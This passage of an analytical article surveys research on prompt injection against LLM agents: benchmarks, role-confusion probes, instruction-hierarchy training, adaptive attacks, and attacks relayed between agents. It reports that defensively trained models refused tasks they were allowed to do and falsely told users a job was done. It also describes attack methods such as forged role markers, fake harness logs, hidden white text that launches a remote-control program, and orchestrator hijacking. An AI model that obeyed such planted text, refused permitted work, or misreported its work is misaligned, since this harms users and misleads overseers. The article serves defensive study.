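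The model's internal representation of injected text therefore affects whether it obeys, but what it represents may not be a perceived role. Yu and his co-authors found the effective directions by comparing runs that the attacker hijacked with runs that resisted, so the directions could reflect suspicion or anything else that differs between such runs. The direction that separated instructions from data in the controlled prompts barely changed the attack success rate on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, which stayed near 35%. Directions also transferred poorly between kinds of attack. One learned from tool output cut the success rate of tool-output attacks from 85% to 15% but had almost no effect on attacks through Slack or stored memory. If models had a single internal direction for "this is an instruction to me", it should have worked on all three.

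### Newer models

The closest thing to a replication on 2026 models is *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* by Gupta and Tembey (2026), two researchers at the security company Operant AI. They built role probes for Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B and ran them on 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless texts. They measured how closely the injected text resembled system text, whereas Ye and his co-authors had measured its resemblance to user text or reasoning.

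| | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks against harmless texts (AUROC) | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Failed attacks against harmless texts (AUROC) | 0.63 | 0.76 |

Successful attacks looked more like system text than failed ones, as role confusion predicts, though the gap on Gemma is small. Part of the difference may come from how the attacks were chosen. To get more successes, the researchers replaced some failed attacks with versions that presented the instruction as authoritative, which might raise the system score by itself. These versions make up 234 of Gemma's 569 successes. A different signal, which tracks how far the model's attention moves away from the user's task, did better, with 0.95 on Qwen and 0.89 on Gemma for successful attacks.

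Outsiders can't read the hidden states of closed models, so they can study only the models' behaviour. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the leading closed models now mostly resist imitated reasoning. They think these models learned to distrust reasoning that sounds unlike their own, but still don't perceive roles correctly. If so, the defence has a drawback, because a model that second-guesses its genuine reasoning no longer acts on it reliably, and people who monitor that reasoning learn less about what the model will do.

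The paper tests no remedy, but it suggests that developers could use role probes to check whether a defence changes how a model represents sources, and to raise an alarm when the measured role does not match the label. Such an alarm would probably be weak by itself, because Gupta and Tembey's role probe reached an AUROC of only 0.71 on Qwen and 0.77 on Gemma across all attacks, successful or not.

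### Making the label stronger

Attacks that forge role labels show that the labels do influence models. *ChatInject* (2025) describes planting text in tool output that imitates the target model's own role markers. In attacks staged as a conversation of several turns, the imitation markers raised the average success rate from 13.8% to 45.6%. Forged markers help an attacker more when the model has learned to rely on real ones. Grok-2, whose format separates roles only weakly, was hardly more vulnerable with the forged markers than without them.

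*ASIDE* (2025), by Zverev and a partly different team, labels tokens as instructions or data in a way that no typed text can copy. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. ASIDE rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, so each pair of numbers (x, y) becomes (−y, x), and leaves instruction tokens unchanged. The model learns to process both kinds during training.

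The rotation adds no parameters, and it raised the separation score in the researchers' tests. The score measures how often a model keeps instructions and data apart, so a higher score doesn't guarantee that it always will. Whoever deploys the model must also specify which text is data, so ASIDE has the same limit as the multi-stream models when agent A reads notes by several authors.

### From web pages to peer agents

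None of these experiments tested messages between agents, so applying the results to peers requires an inference. Agents built on the same model write alike. In the four-model test by Ye and colleagues, each model's own replies still scored 85–98% as assistant text when placed under a tool label. If A and B run on the same model, A's hidden states may therefore represent B's note as something A wrote. If B pasted its working into the notes, A's hidden states might represent that working as A's own reasoning. A could then act on B's conclusion without checking it, even if B had drawn the conclusion from the stranger's web page.

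The receiving agent might equally mistake B's note for a command from the user, since "please raise the upload timeout" is just what a user would type. A similar mistake may already happen within a single agent. Ye and colleagues cite reports of Claude writing text that sounds like a user's command and then, in later turns, following it as though the user had sent it.

Some evidence also goes against the inference. When *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models whether they had written a passage, most fell short of the study's 90% baseline, and when asked to pick the author from a list, they did little better than the 10% expected from guessing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the wider findings on self-recognition mixed. Its own experiments suggest that models can check text against their earlier internal activity to tell whether they meant to write it.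 A had no earlier intention to write B's note, so this kind of check could lead A to mark the note as not its own.

I doubt that the self-recognition results settle much, though.

The probes measure a model's hidden states, which can still place a passage with the model's own output when the model answers wrongly about who wrote it. Performance also depends on the test conditions. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), six models identified their own contributions almost perfectly when the test made few demands on memory. After a delay, they did better on material from outside. An agent deep in a long session may be closer to the delayed condition.

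There appears to be no published direct test. Such a test would give A the same request under the same tool label, in versions written by A's own model, a different model and a person, and record both the role scores and whether A complies. Repeating it with messages that the harness delivers under B's name would show how far a truthful label can offset a familiar style.

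## Tests of single agents that read hostile tool output

Developers mostly judge an agent by what it does when a tool returns a third party's instruction, regardless of its hidden states. They need a standard for what the agent should have done before they can call a result a failure.

### What developers tell their models to do

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, tool output and the model's own earlier messages have no authority by default. Outside text in a user's or developer's message also loses the authority it would otherwise have if they quote it or mark it as untrusted. An earlier edition, quoted by thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, already required models to treat instructions in quoted text, attachments and tool output as information.

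Users often paste text without marking it as quoted. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes an article about productivity and asks for a summary to email to colleagues. The article's last line is an instruction to search the user's mail for Social Security numbers and forward any that turn up. Judged by role alone, that line counts as a user instruction because it is in the user's message. The assistant should write the summary, mention the odd line, and not act on it unless the user repeats the request. In another example, a web page about a tax credit recommends checking eligibility at a URL with placeholders for the reader's Social Security number and income. The page reads like ordinary advice, but opening the URL with those details filled in would send them to whoever runs the site, so the assistant should look for a better source.

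Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should treat instructions as information if they come from anyone or anything other than its principals (Anthropic, operators and users). These other sources include AI agents, documents, search results and tool output. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should consider them when deciding how to help, but it shouldn't simply carry them out.

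Under the constitution, an agent that starts subagents also acts as their operator or user. The subagents should follow its instructions, while anything they send back counts as information. OpenAI requires an agent that delegates work to keep its subagents within the scope the user agreed to and to pass on any order to stop.

Neither agent A nor agent B directs the other. Under Anthropic's rule, B's request for a longer timeout is information that A can act on if doing so would help the user. Under OpenAI's rule, the request has no authority of its own if the harness delivers it as a tool message, but it has the user's authority if delivered as a user message. A model that follows this rule perfectly can still obey the wrong party if the harness assigns the message the wrong role.

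### Training a model to rank its instructions

Eric Wallace and co-authors at OpenAI described the standard training method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on synthetic conversations to follow a lower-ranked instruction when it was compatible with higher-ranked ones, and to answer as if it weren't there when it conflicted with them. They made the simplifying assumption that the model should ignore every instruction it encountered while browsing or using tools. That assumption suits a chatbot that looks things up, but a coding agent has to act on some tool output, such as an error message that names a missing package.

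OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes a successor called IH-Challenge, a set of tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model's answers are scored and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI found three problems with applying it in the obvious way. A model may break a high-ranked instruction because the instruction was too complicated, and such a failure teaches it nothing about rank. A second model used for scoring can misjudge subtle conflicts between instructions. And a model can learn to score well by refusing everything.

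Each task in IH-Challenge therefore contains a very simple instruction from a higher-ranked role, such as to answer only yes or no, and a lower-ranked message that tries to get the model to break it. A short program checks the answer. OpenAI designed the set so that no single trick, such as refusing, would score well on every task. It then trained a version of GPT-5 Mini on the tasks and compared it with the original (higher is better in every row):

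| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's instruction against user's, internal test | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System instruction against developer's, internal test | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Developer's instruction against user's, TensorTrust attacks | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Avoiding needless refusals, IH-Challenge | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Avoiding needless refusals, TensorTrust | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Share of chats judged better than o1's | 0.71 | 0.66 |

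OpenAI lists the last three rows under the heading "No capability regressions", although the chat comparison fell by 0.05 and a second preference score fell by 0.06. Training seems to have made the model better at ranking instructions but slightly less pleasant to talk to.

In the conflicts in the table, both sides are allowed to give the model instructions, but tool output has no such authority by default. OpenAI reports that the trained model also resisted injections in tool output better on a public benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, and on an internal one that includes attacks like one demonstrated on an early version of its Atlas browser. It describes the gain as substantial on its internal static test, which uses a fixed list of attacks written without studying the model under test.

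### How a benchmark scores an agent

A typical benchmark gives an agent a user's task and some tools in a simulated world. The designers plant an instruction in something that a tool will return, such as an email that the agent has to read to finish the task. They then check whether the agent did what the user asked and whether it did what the planted instruction asked. They also run the tasks without planted text, which gives three scores in total: the share of tasks finished normally, the share finished under attack, and the attack success rate. All three are necessary because an agent that often stops early can have a low attack success rate only because it rarely gets far enough to follow the planted instruction.

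Later work relies most on two benchmarks from 2024, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases built from 17 tools for users' tasks and 62 for attackers' tasks. Some planted instructions are meant to cause direct harm, while others are meant to make the agent collect private data and send it on. Attacks of the second kind count as successful only if the agent does both. AgentDojo simulates an office, a bank, a travel agency and a Slack workspace, with 97 user tasks and 629 security cases.

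The same model can do very differently on the two. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, tested three open models without any defence:

| Model | InjecAgent: attack success | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: tasks finished, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.0% | 39.5% | 84.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 26.7% | 11.7% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0% | 5.8% | 88.7% |

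Gemma seems nearly immune if judged only by its InjecAgent scores. Nemotron's lower attack success rate on AgentDojo may partly reflect limited ability, since it finishes less than half of the ordinary tasks and may often fail at the attacker's task too. A single attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used and what share of ordinary tasks the model finished.

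### An agent with real accounts

Simulations leave out much of what surrounds an agent in use, including the software that assigns each message its role. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) attacked a working installation of OpenClaw, an agent that people can message through chat apps and connect to their email and files. The agent ran on a rented server and had a shell, a browser, test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, a folder of invented personal files, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small real balance. The attacker wanted the agent to send out wallet files or a summary of private mail, transfer money, turn off the firewall, or run an unknown script.

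Each of the benchmark's 169 cases combines a route to the agent, a way of presenting the instruction and a goal. Each case ran once per model. GPT-5.3 judged the records of the runs, and the researchers checked for traces such as sent emails and transactions. An attack counted as successful only if the planted content influenced the agent and the agent achieved the attacker's goal.

| Route (cases) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
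|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local file (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code package (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web tutorial (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The group-chat attacks were the least sophisticated. The attacker belonged to the same group as the agent, addressed it by name and stated the request, without hidden text or forged approval. All 75 attempts succeeded. The researchers found that OpenClaw's code adds group members' messages to the context under the role "user", just like the owner's, while text from tools gets a separate role. No label showed the models that a message came from someone other than the owner, so a model that gave user messages a user's authority was doing what its developer had trained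 it to do.

Zhao and colleagues call this difference in roles one of the main causes. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the role. The group messages also addressed the agent directly, and the agent had no other task to do. OpenClaw's default setting lets anyone in a group make requests of the agent, which makes it more likely to obey group messages regardless of their role. Measuring the role's effect would require sending the same messages under the role for tool results.

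One of the email attacks forges tool output. The body of the email imitates a log line from the harness, the record of a completed tool call, and a passage of the model's own reasoning, and then makes its request. This template accounts for 5 of the 50 cases on each of three routes: email, local file and web tutorial. The published results give success rates by route, not by template. Attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in only one of those 150 cases, so the forgery worked on it at most once in 15 attempts. In the web tutorial, the forgery never worked on GPT-5.3-Codex, Kimi K2.5 or GLM-5. The totals don't show how often it worked by email or file on models other than Claude Opus 4.6.

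In the local-file cases, the user asked the agent to complete the items on a to-do list in order, and the attacker had added an instruction at the end. Because the user had delegated authority to the file, the model had to notice that one item went beyond anything the user could have meant. GLM-5 missed it in half the cases. The user also delegated authority to the web tutorial by asking the agent to follow its setup steps, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro ever carried out the attacker's addition. The other models may trust a file on their own machine more than a web page, as OpenAI recommends for files in the working folder.

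The code-package cases hardly test a model's judgement about text, because the attacker's code runs as soon as the agent imports the package, whether or not the model has read it. Without the code-package and group-chat cases, the attack success rate falls to 0.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 (1 in 150) and 18% for GPT-5.3-Codex (27 in 150). Group chat accounts for 15 of the 18 successful attacks on Claude.

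The researchers also tested a defence on GPT-5.3-Codex. A filter looks for known attack patterns before the model reads anything, and ordinary software then allows each tool call, blocks it or holds it for a person to approve. No attack succeeded. On 123 harmless tasks, the software held 8 of 899 tool calls and blocked 1. But the researchers wrote seven of the defence's rules for this agent's wallet, mail and firewall, and they make no claim about other attacks.

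### One attempt and a hundred

Each LivePI case ran once, whereas an attacker can send a second email. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attack has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attacks have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Even a perfect score on a small test doesn't rule out a rate that high. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 50 local-file attacks, but a model that failed independently 5.8% of the time would also resist all 50 in about one test out of 20.

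Some developers now publish results for repeated attempts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), which reports the model's safety tests, includes a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, these rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The lower actual rates suggest that attacks almost always fail in some scenarios and soon succeed in others. The single-attempt average therefore overstates the risk for well-protected tasks and understates it for vulnerable ones.

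The success rate of attacks depends on the setting as well as the number of attempts. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports tests with software that revises its attacks. In a coding environment, none succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen and used extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. Terminal agents are closer to the coding environment, though many also browse the web.

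According to Zhao and colleagues, the system card for Anthropic's newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, again reports adaptive tests in coding, computer-use and browser environments, along with the Agent Red Teaming benchmark. That benchmark came from a public competition in which people submitted 1.8 million attacks on several leading agents. Its organisers keep most of it private so that developers can't train on the answers, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests.

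TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI's tests found improved resistance to direct injection in GPT-5.6. That result is little evidence of how well an agent exposed to injection mainly through its tools would resist it. TechRepublic still advises developers to check every tool call against the user's authorization and to require a person's approval for payments, data exports and destructive operations.

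### Attacks revised against the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Milad Nasr and co-authors tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their automated attacks adapted to each defence by repeatedly proposing candidate texts, running them against the defended system, scoring the results, and using the best ones to propose better candidates. Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. People competing for prize money got past every defence they faced.

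One of those defences was spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so the model can recognise it. In the simplest version, the harness puts delimiters around each tool result, and the system prompt tells the model to ignore instructions between them. Other versions put a special character between the words or encode the whole text. The Microsoft researchers who introduced the method in 2024 reported that it cut attack success from over 50% to under 2%. Nasr and his co-authors tested it on AgentDojo, along with prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after each tool result. By searching for better attacks, they raised the success rate above 95% against both.

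Even against fixed attacks, how well delimiters work depends on the model. In tests by Dhouib and colleagues, spotlighting cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 5.8% to 0.9% for Qwen3.8-27B, which also finished slightly more of its tasks. The rate barely changed for Nemotron (11.7% to 11.4%) and rose for Gemma (39.5% to 43.9%). Qwen was already the most resistant of the three, so delimiters may only help models that are good at keeping to their system prompt. This would fit the evidence that models identify the source of text partly by its style, since delimiters leave the style unchanged.

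Adaptive attacks matter more when the attacker can observe how the agent responds. Someone who plants text in a web page and never learns what happened has no feedback for improving the attack. But many agents are products that anyone can buy, so an attacker can practise on their own copy before targeting the victim's. A high success rate under adaptive attack is therefore good evidence that a defence is weak, but a low rate may only mean that the attack was poor.

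Dhouib and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to attack their own defence with PISmith, a 2026 tool that uses reinforcement learning to improve injections. PISmith learns from partial successes, but it had none for most combinations of model and defence. The researchers reported that a failed search does not prove a defence is robust, and they limited their claims to fixed attacks.

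The same questions apply to detectors, which also raise false alarms. *What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that uses the model's attention weights to find the text that guided a tool call, then checks whether the provider of that text had enough authority for the call. In tests on InjecAgent and on attacks hidden in tool descriptions, it caught 93.4% of unauthorized calls and wrongly flagged 6.7% of legitimate ones. At that rate, an agent that makes 50 legitimate calls in a session would trigger about three false alarms on average. The detector identifies the provider from existing labels and delimiters, so if those list agent A's shared notes as one source, it would assign B's request and the stranger's advice to the same provider.

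### Agents that distrust what they need

The opposite error, ignoring an instruction the agent should follow, is harder to see in benchmark scores. Dhouib and colleagues found it in models trained to resist injection. In one example, the user asks an agent to change a password and to finish without further help. A tool returns a message saying that a verification code has been emailed. The model without this training reads the email, finds the code and changes the password. A defended version stops and asks the user for the code, although it could have read the email itself.

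The researchers collected 11 such tasks, none of which contained an attack, and compared two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce fixed example answers. SecAlign++ instead shows the model pairs of answers, one to the legitimate request and one to the injected instruction, and raises the probability of the first relative to the second. The undefended models completed all 11 tasks. Models trained with SecAlign++ left 6 unfinished, and those trained with supervised fine-tuning completed none. Worse, in several cases the model told the user the job was done when it wasn't.

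These numbers don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers chose or designed the tasks to illustrate it. They attribute the problem to training that repeatedly penalizes a model for following directions in tool output and seldom rewards it for following good ones. The model then learns the simplest rule that fits, which is to read tool output for facts and never do what it suggests. The simplifying assumption in OpenAI's 2024 work would push a model toward the same rule.

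Their own method, RAISED, changes both the examples and the target. A frozen copy of the model first generates small tool-use tasks, each with a working set of tools and a program that checks for success. Many can be completed only by acting on something a tool returns, such as a corrected record number in an error message. For some tasks, the researchers had the model phrase the genuine guidance to resemble an injection, so that the trained model would not learn to reject guidance by its wording alone. The frozen copy then solves each task, and separate calls to it write attacks and insert them into the tool output. The researchers kept 10,000 solved tasks for each model.

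A second copy, the student, then learns from these records. At every token i of the recorded solution, the training reduces the gap between two sets of probabilities:

loss = Σᵢ KL(qᵢ ‖ pᵢ)

Here qᵢ contains the frozen copy's probabilities for the next token when it reads the clean record, and pᵢ contains the student's. The student reads the clean record in about half the examples and the attacked one in the rest. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the frozen copy gives a probability near 1 to opening the email that contains the code when there is no attack, the student is trained to give the same probability when that email also contains a stranger's instruction. The student learns to act as though the attack were missing, while the genuine guidance stays in place.

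AgentDyn is a newer benchmark whose tasks can include helpful instructions from third parties as well as planted ones.

| Gemma-4-12B | AgentDojo: finished, no attack | AgentDojo: finished under attack | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: finished, no attack | AgentDyn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 1.0% |
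| RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

SecAlign++ and RAISED both stop nearly all of these attacks, but they differ in how many ordinary tasks the agent still finishes. The difference is largest on AgentDyn, where the model finishes about a quarter fewer tasks with SecAlign++ than without it. Supervised fine-tuning on a different set of examples was an extreme case, holding attack success on AgentDyn to 1.5% while the agent finished only 17.5% of its ordinary tasks.

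General tests of tool use don't reliably reveal this damage. On WorkBench, a set of office tasks without attacks, SecAlign++ raised Gemma's score from 55.9% to 66.0%. Longer training can also harm abilities unrelated to tools. With twice as many steps of SecAlign++, the success rate of attacks on Nemotron in AgentDojo fell from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the model's score on a set of short programming problems fell from 64.6% to 13.4%.

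The tasks that depend on a tool's guidance seem to account for much of RAISED's advantage. When the researchers stopped steering the model towards such tasks and changed nothing else, the share of finished tasks fell from 83.5% to 80.8% on AgentDojo and from 60.0% to 56.7% on AgentDyn. The second difference is not much larger than the variation between training runs. The researchers also gave SecAlign++ less training than its inventors had and, following the original recipe, trained it on examples without tools, which weakens the comparison with RAISED.

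RAISED weakens the trade-off between the two errors, at least for fixed attacks on models of up to 30 billion parameters. It doesn't tell the model anything about who wrote the text. Guidance and attack arrive in the same tool result, sometimes in similar wording, so the model has to learn which serves the user's task. The model call that generated the training attacks did not include the user's request, so most of those attacks were probably unrelated or only loosely related to it. An attacker who knows the task can do better, for instance by planting a false setup step in the documentation of a package the agent is installing.

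Agent A's notes contain a harmless example of the same difficulty. An agent trained with RAISED would probably raise the timeout, because B's request clearly helps the test pass. It might well follow the stranger's advice about compression too, because that advice also concerns the upload.

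## Tests in which one agent sends instructions to another

In the single-agent tests, hostile text usually came from a document, an email or a web page. Agent B's request for a longer timeout comes from another agent on the same job, and a model may treat such a request more leniently than text in a file. Experiments on teams of agents suggest that models often do, but most of these experiments changed other things besides the source of the text.

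### One harmful command by three routes

In 2025, Italian security researchers compared three ways of getting the same command to an agent. The command unpacked and started a program that gave the attacker control of the computer. They counted an attack as successful if the program ran and connected to the attacker's machine. They ran every test in isolated virtual machines.

On the direct route, an agent with a terminal received the command in a user's message. On the document route, the agent could also search a collection of documents, and the researchers hid the command in one of them as tiny white text on a white background. An innocent user's question then led the agent to that document. On the peer route, which the researchers call "inter-agent trust exploitation", one agent searched the documents and could call a second agent, which had the terminal.

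The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open models. The system prompts were a few sentences long and asked the agent to work "efficiently and securely". The researchers left out stronger security instructions to measure the models' own resistance.

The direct route worked on 17 of the 18 models (94.4%), the document route on 15 (83.3%) and the peer route on all 18. The peer route worked even on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3, which had resisted the document route, and on Llama 4, which had resisted both other routes. On the peer route, the system still answered the user's question correctly in about 90% of attempts, so the user would rarely have noticed anything wrong. The researchers conclude that models apply looser rules to requests from other agents than to requests from people.

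The headline figures are weaker evidence for this than they look. The gap between 94.4% and 100% comes from a single model, Llama 4. A model counted as vulnerable if any one of six prompts worked on it, so trying more prompts can raise the percentages but never lower them. The first version of the paper, from July 2025, covered 17 models and gave figures of 41.2% for the direct route, 52.9% for the document and 82.4% for the peer. Peers looked twice as persuasive as users in that version, but only slightly more persuasive in the revised one.

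### Counting attempts instead of models

The researchers made the six prompts by combining two messages with three forms of the command. One message replaced some letters with digits and demanded that the agent run the command at once, without asking for confirmation. The other presented the command as a compulsory first step in answering any question on a certain topic. The detailed results give one outcome for each model and prompt, or 108 per route, which makes it possible to count successful attempts:

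| Message | Direct | Document | Peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent order with odd spelling | 61% | 50% | 91% |
| Compulsory first step | 87% | 67% | 72% |
| Both | 74% | 58% | 81% |

The urgent order worked much better on the peer route than on the direct one, but the compulsory first step worked worse. Greater trust in peers cannot explain both results by itself, because it should have helped both messages.

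The models also differ. Six of them ran the command more often on the peer route than on the direct route, seven equally often, and five less often. The largest increases were in models that had mostly refused the direct request:

| Model | Direct (of 6) | Document (of 6) | Peer (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 5 |
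| GPT-4o | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6 | 4 | 4 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 showed little resistance even in single-agent tests. The result matters most for models like the two Claudes, whose developers might have expected their refusals in those tests to carry over to a team of agents.

### Was it trust in peers?

The researchers argue that only trust between agents can explain the difference, because they kept the agents' internal structure the same. But the routes also differed in the wording that the agent with the terminal received, the authority that that agent's instructions gave the sender, and the number of models involved.

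The change in wording probably explains part of the effect. In a log that the researchers published, the first agent passes on the bare command without the surrounding pressure to run it. The second agent therefore never receives the odd spelling or the order not to ask questions, which could have revealed that an attacker wrote the request. This fits the jump from 61% to 91% for the urgent order, which originally had the most suspicious wording.

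The peer route also required the first agent to pass the command on and the second to run it. A single Llama 4 agent never ran the command when it found it in a document, but a pair of Llama 4 agents did in four of six attempts. The first agent may have been more willing to delegate the command than to run it, or the second may have trusted the first. The results cover only the pair, so they don't separate these explanations or show which agent stopped the attacks that failed.

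The operator told the second agent in its system prompt that other agents would invoke it to complete specific operations. This in effect gave those agents authority to assign it work, as Anthropic's constitution also does for an agent that starts a subagent. The second agent was therefore taking orders from a principal, whereas B is only A's colleague. Running the program was still a failure, because the operator had asked for secure work in the same prompt, and a principal's request doesn't make an unexplained, disguised program safe. The agent misjudged the command, but it may have judged the sender's authority correctly.

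The request's message role may have added to this. Agent frameworks commonly start a second agent by passing it the first agent's request as a user message. If that happened here, the relay gave text from a document the authority of a user, much as OpenClaw's harness did with strangers' group-chat messages in the LivePI tests. In both cases the model may have responded to the role and the apparent assignment, regardless of whether the sender was an AI.

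As a control, the researchers could send the second agent the same bare command from an agent and from a person, keeping the system prompt and role the same. If compliance were equal, the sender's identity would have had no effect. They could then repeat the test with a system prompt that described the sender as a colleague without authority, which is the case relevant to B's note.

The researchers also tried limiting the second agent's tools in the revised paper, replacing its terminal with a tool meant only to check whether another computer responds over the network. In one published example, the model bypassed this restriction by putting the harmful command in the field for the computer's address. A narrow tool therefore protects the system only if its code checks what the model puts in each field. The researchers propose placing software between the agent and the terminal to analyse each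 command before it runs, whoever requested it.

### How a file becomes an order

Many multi-agent systems have an orchestrator, an agent that divides up the user's task and tells the others what to do. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov showed in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) how an attacker can exploit this arrangement. Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI applications, summarizes one of their attacks in *Agent System Orchestration Hijack*.

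The user asks what a file contains. The orchestrator sends a file-reading agent to read it, and this agent returns the file's text, which imitates a security error. The orchestrator infers from the error that it has to run the file to answer the user. It then tells a third agent, which can execute code, to run it, and the file opens a connection to the attacker.

| Message | What the recipient sees | Authority |
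|---|---|---|
| File to file-reading agent | An error message in a file | None: it is tool output |
| File-reading agent to orchestrator | A report of what the file contains | None: it is information from a subagent |
| Orchestrator to code-running agent | A request to run the file | That of the agent in charge |

The file-reading agent did its job by reporting the text accurately. The code-running agent got an order from the agent it was supposed to obey. Only the orchestrator made a clear mistake, when it inferred what the task required. A rule telling every agent to ignore instructions in files might not have prevented this, because an error message can look like a fact about the system.

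The text gained authority in the last step. If the code-running agent had read the file itself, it could have recognised the suggestion as tool output. Instead it received a request from the orchestrator, which contained none of the attacker's words except perhaps the name of the file. An exact record of who sent each message would show a legitimate order from a legitimate sender. To detect the problem, the harness would have to track that the order depended on the contents of an untrusted file.

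The same could happen to the advice about compression in the shared notes. Suppose that A decides to follow it and starts a subagent to change the configuration. Under Anthropic's rule, the subagent should normally comply with instructions from the agent that started it, so the stranger's advice now has A's authority, although it had none when A read it.

A relayed instruction can gain permissions as well as authority. In August 2026, Cyber Security News reported in *A Malicious GitHub Issue Could Turn Google’s AI Agent Against Its Own* that one of Google's code repositories had both an agent open to the public and a more privileged one reserved for trusted maintainers, and that an attacker could use one against the other.

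### Hostile agents compared with injected text

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) tests the worst case, in which an attacker already controls one agent in the team, whereas the experiments above began with text that an attacker had planted. Its benchmark, BAD-ACTS, has five simulated teams: a travel service, a personal assistant, a financial newspaper, a small software company and a group of agents debating a question. It includes 238 harmful actions, such as deleting files, buying things without permission or putting security flaws into code.

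For each action, the researchers gave one agent a secret goal in its system prompt. They told it to keep playing its normal role and, if necessary, to convince the other agents that the action was relevant to their work. They excluded cases in which the hostile agent had the tool to perform the action itself. The team then worked until the agent in charge ended the session or, failing that, stopped after 50 turns. The researchers repeated this with each eligible agent as the hostile one, and ran the whole experiment three times. All the agents in a team used the same model.

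They also tried two attacks with fixed text. In one, they added an order to the user's request telling the agents to ignore earlier instructions and perform the harmful action. In the other, they put a similar order in a tool's output, telling the agent that read it to repeat an assignment to another agent, identified by name. Both attacks used a stock phrase that has been common in prompt injections since 2022.

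The first column below counts an action as achieved if at least one choice of hostile agent succeeded:

| Model | Hostile agent | Text in user's request | Text in tool output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 67.6% | 52.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 70B | 81.7% | 64.1% | 30.9% |
| Mistral Nemo | 58.7% | 57.8% | 37.7% |
| Command-R | 48.6% | 35.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 70.8% | 60.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3 | 40.1% | 40.6% | 37.6% |
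| GPT-4o-mini | 62.4% | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | not reported | not reported |

For the six models with all three results, the unweighted averages are 61% for a hostile agent, 52% for text in the user's request and 35% for text in tool output. The tool tests omit the debate team, which has no tools. The lower average for tool output than for the user's request is what one would expect if models gave user messages more weight, but the two fixed texts differ. The attack through tool output also required one agent to repeat the instruction before another could carry it out.

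### Why the hostile agents did better

Nöther and colleagues believe that agents are better at manipulation than fixed text. This is plausible, since a hostile agent can fit its argument to the task. In the travel team, for example, it could present an unwanted purchase as part of the itinerary. It also knows which other agent has the necessary tool, and it can try again after a refusal. The fixed text contains only one demand, in wording that probably appeared often in the models' training data.

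However, part of the gap comes from how the benchmark counts successes. A team has several possible traitors, and the hostile-agent column counts an action as successful if any of them succeeds. If an action had four eligible traitors and each had an independent 20% chance, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. The fixed-text results include no such choice of attacker. Averaging over the possible traitors would be fairer, and the average can't be higher than the figures in the table. It would remove some of the hostile agents' apparent advantage, though how much depends on how evenly the successes are spread among the traitors.

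The personal assistant is an exception that the overall averages hide. In this team, a planner assigns all the work, and specialists manage notes, bank transfers, web searches and the calendar. Text in tool output did better than a hostile agent for four of the six models:

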